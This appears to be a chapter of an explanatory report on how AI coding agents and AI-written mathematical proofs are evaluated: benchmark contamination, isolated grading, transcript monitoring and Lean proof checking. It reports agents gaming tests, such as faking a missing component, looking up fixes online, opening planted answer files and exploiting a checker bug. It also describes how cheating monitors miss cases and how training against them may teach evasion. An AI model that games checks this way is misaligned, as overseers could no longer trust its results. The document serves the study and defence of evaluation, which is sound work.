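Keeping a test set private prevents models from learning its answers in training. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experts write privately, although these cost more than tasks taken from public projects. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks. Outside audits found many of the flaws in SWE-bench, and a private benchmark may have just as many. A company that keeps its own tests private also has an incentive to choose tests its models do well on.

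SWE-rebench keeps collecting new bugs from public projects, so people can test a model on tasks that are newer than the model and therefore less likely to be in its training data. But the supply is limited, and the difficulty varies from month to month, so a model that scores 60% in March and another that scores 65% in June may be equally good. A fair comparison requires running both on the same tasks, but by then the older tasks may be in the newer model's training data.

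A company choosing a coding agent could combine the two approaches by testing candidates on bugs its own programmers recently fixed. The code is private, the tasks are new, and they are the kind of work the agent would do.

Neither approach strengthens weak tests or prevents tampering. Even when tasks come from recent public bugs, an agent with internet access can find the fixes online.

### Isolated grading and transcripts

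To stop agents from looking up answers, testers have to control what the agents can access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running the benchmark without network access and deleting all project history from after the fault was reported.

Grading also needs a separate environment. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes to the project, apply them to a clean copy and run the tests there. Some agents couldn't download a component they needed because the internet was blocked, so they made a fake one outside the project. Their solutions passed the tests in the environment where they had worked but failed in the clean one, which exposed the fake.

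A fake component inside the project would survive the move, so the researchers also inspect the changes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of longer projects, treats everything an agent writes as potentially hostile. Its graders rebuild each program from the source code and run it with permissions that don't let it change the score or read the expected results. Its developers also attacked the graders before releasing the benchmark.

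Isolation is the best protection against tampering, but it makes the test less like real work, where programmers can search the web. Supervised exams have the same drawback. Isolation also doesn't fix weak tests. The wrong solutions on 23 of 100 tasks came from a benchmark with isolated grading.

Reading an agent's transcript, the record of its actions and reasoning, can reveal problems that the score doesn't show. METR has used two methods to decide which runs to read closely. One flags suspiciously high scores, and the other has an AI model look for cheating. On one set of runs, the first method found three real cases and the second found four, with two in common. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, both probably missed about one more case, although five known cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

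Newer tools may be better at detecting cheating. The automated reader in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had judged to be cheating. It missed the eleventh because the record didn't include the relevant file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes detection easier by planting files that an agent has no legitimate reason to open. Every case it records is genuine cheating, but agents can also cheat without opening those files, so the measured rates are minimums.

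Transcripts also help to find broken tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a tool called Docent revealed benchmarks with several unsolvable problems. Using the results of transcript analysis in training is riskier. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and then fix them.

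### Two scorers for the same work

Another approach is to grade the same work with two scorers, one easy to game and one hard to game. Suppose an agent can see some tests while it works, and the evaluator keeps others hidden. One agent passes the visible tests on 90% of tasks and the hidden tests on 86%. Another passes the visible tests on 95% and the hidden tests on 70%. An evaluator using only the visible tests would rank the second agent higher, but that agent's 25-point drop on the hidden tests suggests that it fitted its solutions to the visible ones.

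Several of the best results on coding agents come from paired comparisons like this. Cursor compared scores with and without access to the fixes, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 used clean copies to find components that passed in the agent's own environment but failed outside it.

A gap between an agent's test pass rate and its acceptance rate under a stricter scorer doesn't prove gaming, because the stricter scorer may reject honest work too. In METR's study, the original human fixes all passed the tests, but maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If an agent passed the tests on 80% of tasks and its passing fixes were as good as the human ones, maintainers would accept its fixes on about 54% of tasks. Only a lower rate would suggest that its passing fixes are worse. An evaluator therefore needs to apply both scorers to work known to be honest to see how large the gap normally is.

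The harder scorer is usually expensive, but a random sample of tasks is often enough. If maintainers review 100 of an agent's passing solutions and accept half, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. As with AI judges, the developer must also keep the harder scorer out of training, or the gap may close without the work improving.

### What current scores still tell us

The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, with isolated grading and no internet access, solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 99.1%. They differ by two tasks out of 642, which is well within the margin of error, so the benchmark can't show which is better.

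The benchmark can still distinguish weaker systems from stronger ones. Scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0% on a subset of 51 tasks that several families of models had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 and Gemini solved 30.

A low score on this benchmark is more informative than a high one. At least one system has solved each task, so a failure doesn't mean the task was impossible. A success could still come from a weak test, or from memory, since the fixes were public before the models were trained. Even so, scores near 99% would be hard to explain by these two problems alone, so they are strong evidence that the best agents can fix most bugs of this kind when the instructions are clear, though they don't show how many of the fixes a maintainer would accept.

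Dan and colleagues suggest that nearly perfect scores make a benchmark useful for checking changes to a coding agent. If a company reruns the benchmark after a change and the agent fails a task that every recent system solves, the change has probably broken something.

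## Computer-checked mathematical proofs

Software called a proof checker can confirm that a mathematical proof covers every case. Apart from rare bugs in the checker, a false theorem can't pass, so an AI can almost never pass the check without writing a valid proof. By contrast, a coding agent can pass a set of tests with a program that works only on the inputs in those tests.

### How Lean checks a proof

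In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) calls a proof formal if every step has been checked down to the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to computers. AI developers mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs.

Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The author of the proof has to supply a number that plays the same role for *n*². Multiplying out gives

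(2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1

so the number is 2*k*² + 2*k*, and Lean checks that the two sides are equal. An author who supplies 2*k*² + *k* gets an error, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

An LLM can find a proof by any method, including guessing. The proof assistant Lean then passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if the rules allow it. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust the proof's author. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, but Lean can list both.

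A checker that accepts no wrong proofs makes a large difference when AI systems produce proofs in bulk. Suppose only one in 1,000 attempts at a hard theorem is right. An AI judge that accepts 1% of wrong proofs would pass about ten wrong ones along with the right one. The checker would pass only the right one, even among a million wrong ones.

Bad writing doesn't make a computer-checked proof less reliable either. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. An editor might have rejected the paper for its prose, but the proof had passed Lean's check.

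### A wrong proof of a true theorem

A proof in ordinary prose can look right and be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and states that neither factor is negative. It looks like a school proof, and the theorem is true, but the factorisation is wrong. At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

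When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation instead. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

Large proofs can have similar mismatches. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate in the paper that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so is weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong, but anyone who reuses the paper's estimate can't rely on the Lean check.

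### The Jacobian conjecture

A reader can verify some results with a short calculation, without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, no two points can land on the same spot, however far apart they are.

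In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but uses only standard algebra.

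Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, and the three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

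### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

The theorem that VP ≠ VNP is a claim that something is impossible, so no single calculation can check it. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains the idea using a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the chosen numbers. The table's permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

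A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer calculate the determinant in several thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that have such a shortcut, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

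Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

*e*^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰, equals *e*^(10 log *n*). Because 4/3 is greater than 1, the number of steps eventually exceeds every such power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

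There are infinitely many possible ways to calculate a permanent, so nobody can test them one by one, and the check has to cover the whole argument. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify both proofs well beyond what journals normally demand.

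Checking longer proofs can require a powerful computer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human checking would still take far more work. At ten seconds a line, someone reading the Fermat proof eight hours a day would need more than twelve years.

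### Bugs in the checker

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let it accept a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one kind of expression. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

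De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the false proof needed a bug in each checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical. He doesn't know of any case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them under human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel can't accept a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program.

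Exploiting a kernel bug is a form of tampering, and AI systems are good at finding such bugs. But once developers fix a bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel, and any that depended on the bug will fail.

### Misstated problems

An easier way to fake a result is to prove a different statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this deliberately with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For whole numbers in Lean, subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to replace the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the weaker requirement that their sum not exceed it. The primes 3 and 3 meet that requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered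 statement is true.

The same thing has happened by accident. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote the proof in Lean within hours. In a Lean forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Tao points out in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that the version without the condition follows from a known result. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the one Erdős seems to have intended.

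Mistakes in formal statements are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems written in Lean. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 misstatements, and they regularly run AI systems on the problems, partly because this can expose faulty statements.

Some mistakes in stating a theorem are discovered because they make it impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will still pass the computer's check.

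Readers also have to check which theorem the Lean code proves. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 results with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it does.

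OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Lean catches this kind of mistake, but three retractions are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. Even if Lean made no difference, three randomly chosen papers would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

### The report on Yang–Mills theory

Checking the statement can require experts. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but for decades nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that it is. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then spent several weeks examining it.

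In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee writes that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

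The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules, but it doesn't check who thought of it or whether the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to look for solutions to 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The project's 13 successes included answers already in the literature.

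A checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem matters. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes, just as a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would. Experts have to judge a theorem's importance. For example, after the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture about ordinary computers, from 95% to 96%.

Experts also have to work out why a result is true. The calculation that refutes the Jacobian conjecture doesn't show why three points map to the same point. Tao traces this to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different roots factors into such a pair in three ways, and each pair corresponds to one of the three points.

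### Other work that is easy to check

Some work outside pure mathematics is also hard to do and easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking them by multiplying 89 by 97 takes only a moment. A school can quickly confirm that a timetable has no clashes, even if making it took a week.

Programmers can also use Lean to prove that software meets an exact specification. Lean (2026), a presentation from the Lean project, gives the example of SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects people's privacy in published statistics. A small error in the noise can destroy the protection, and ordinary tests could easily miss the error. SampCert's developers wrote more than 12,000 lines of Lean to prove that its noise has the right distribution.

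Often only part of a task is easy to check. A driver can measure whether a delivery route is under 100 km, but can't tell from the route whether a shorter one exists. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore requires a Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation, which makes many more research problems usable than if every answer had to be an object that a program can check.

Most writing, advice and research can't be checked the way a computer checks a proof, because nobody can fully specify in advance what would make the work good. A manager who asks for a report on why sales fell can check its arithmetic and quotations, but the explanation may be wrong even if those are all correct. Someone who takes advice to change jobs never finds out how staying would have gone.

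Even a precisely stated conclusion may depend on facts that a proof can't establish. Lean could confirm that a drug trial's conclusion follows from its data and statistical assumptions, but not that the patients took the drug or that the researchers recorded every side effect.
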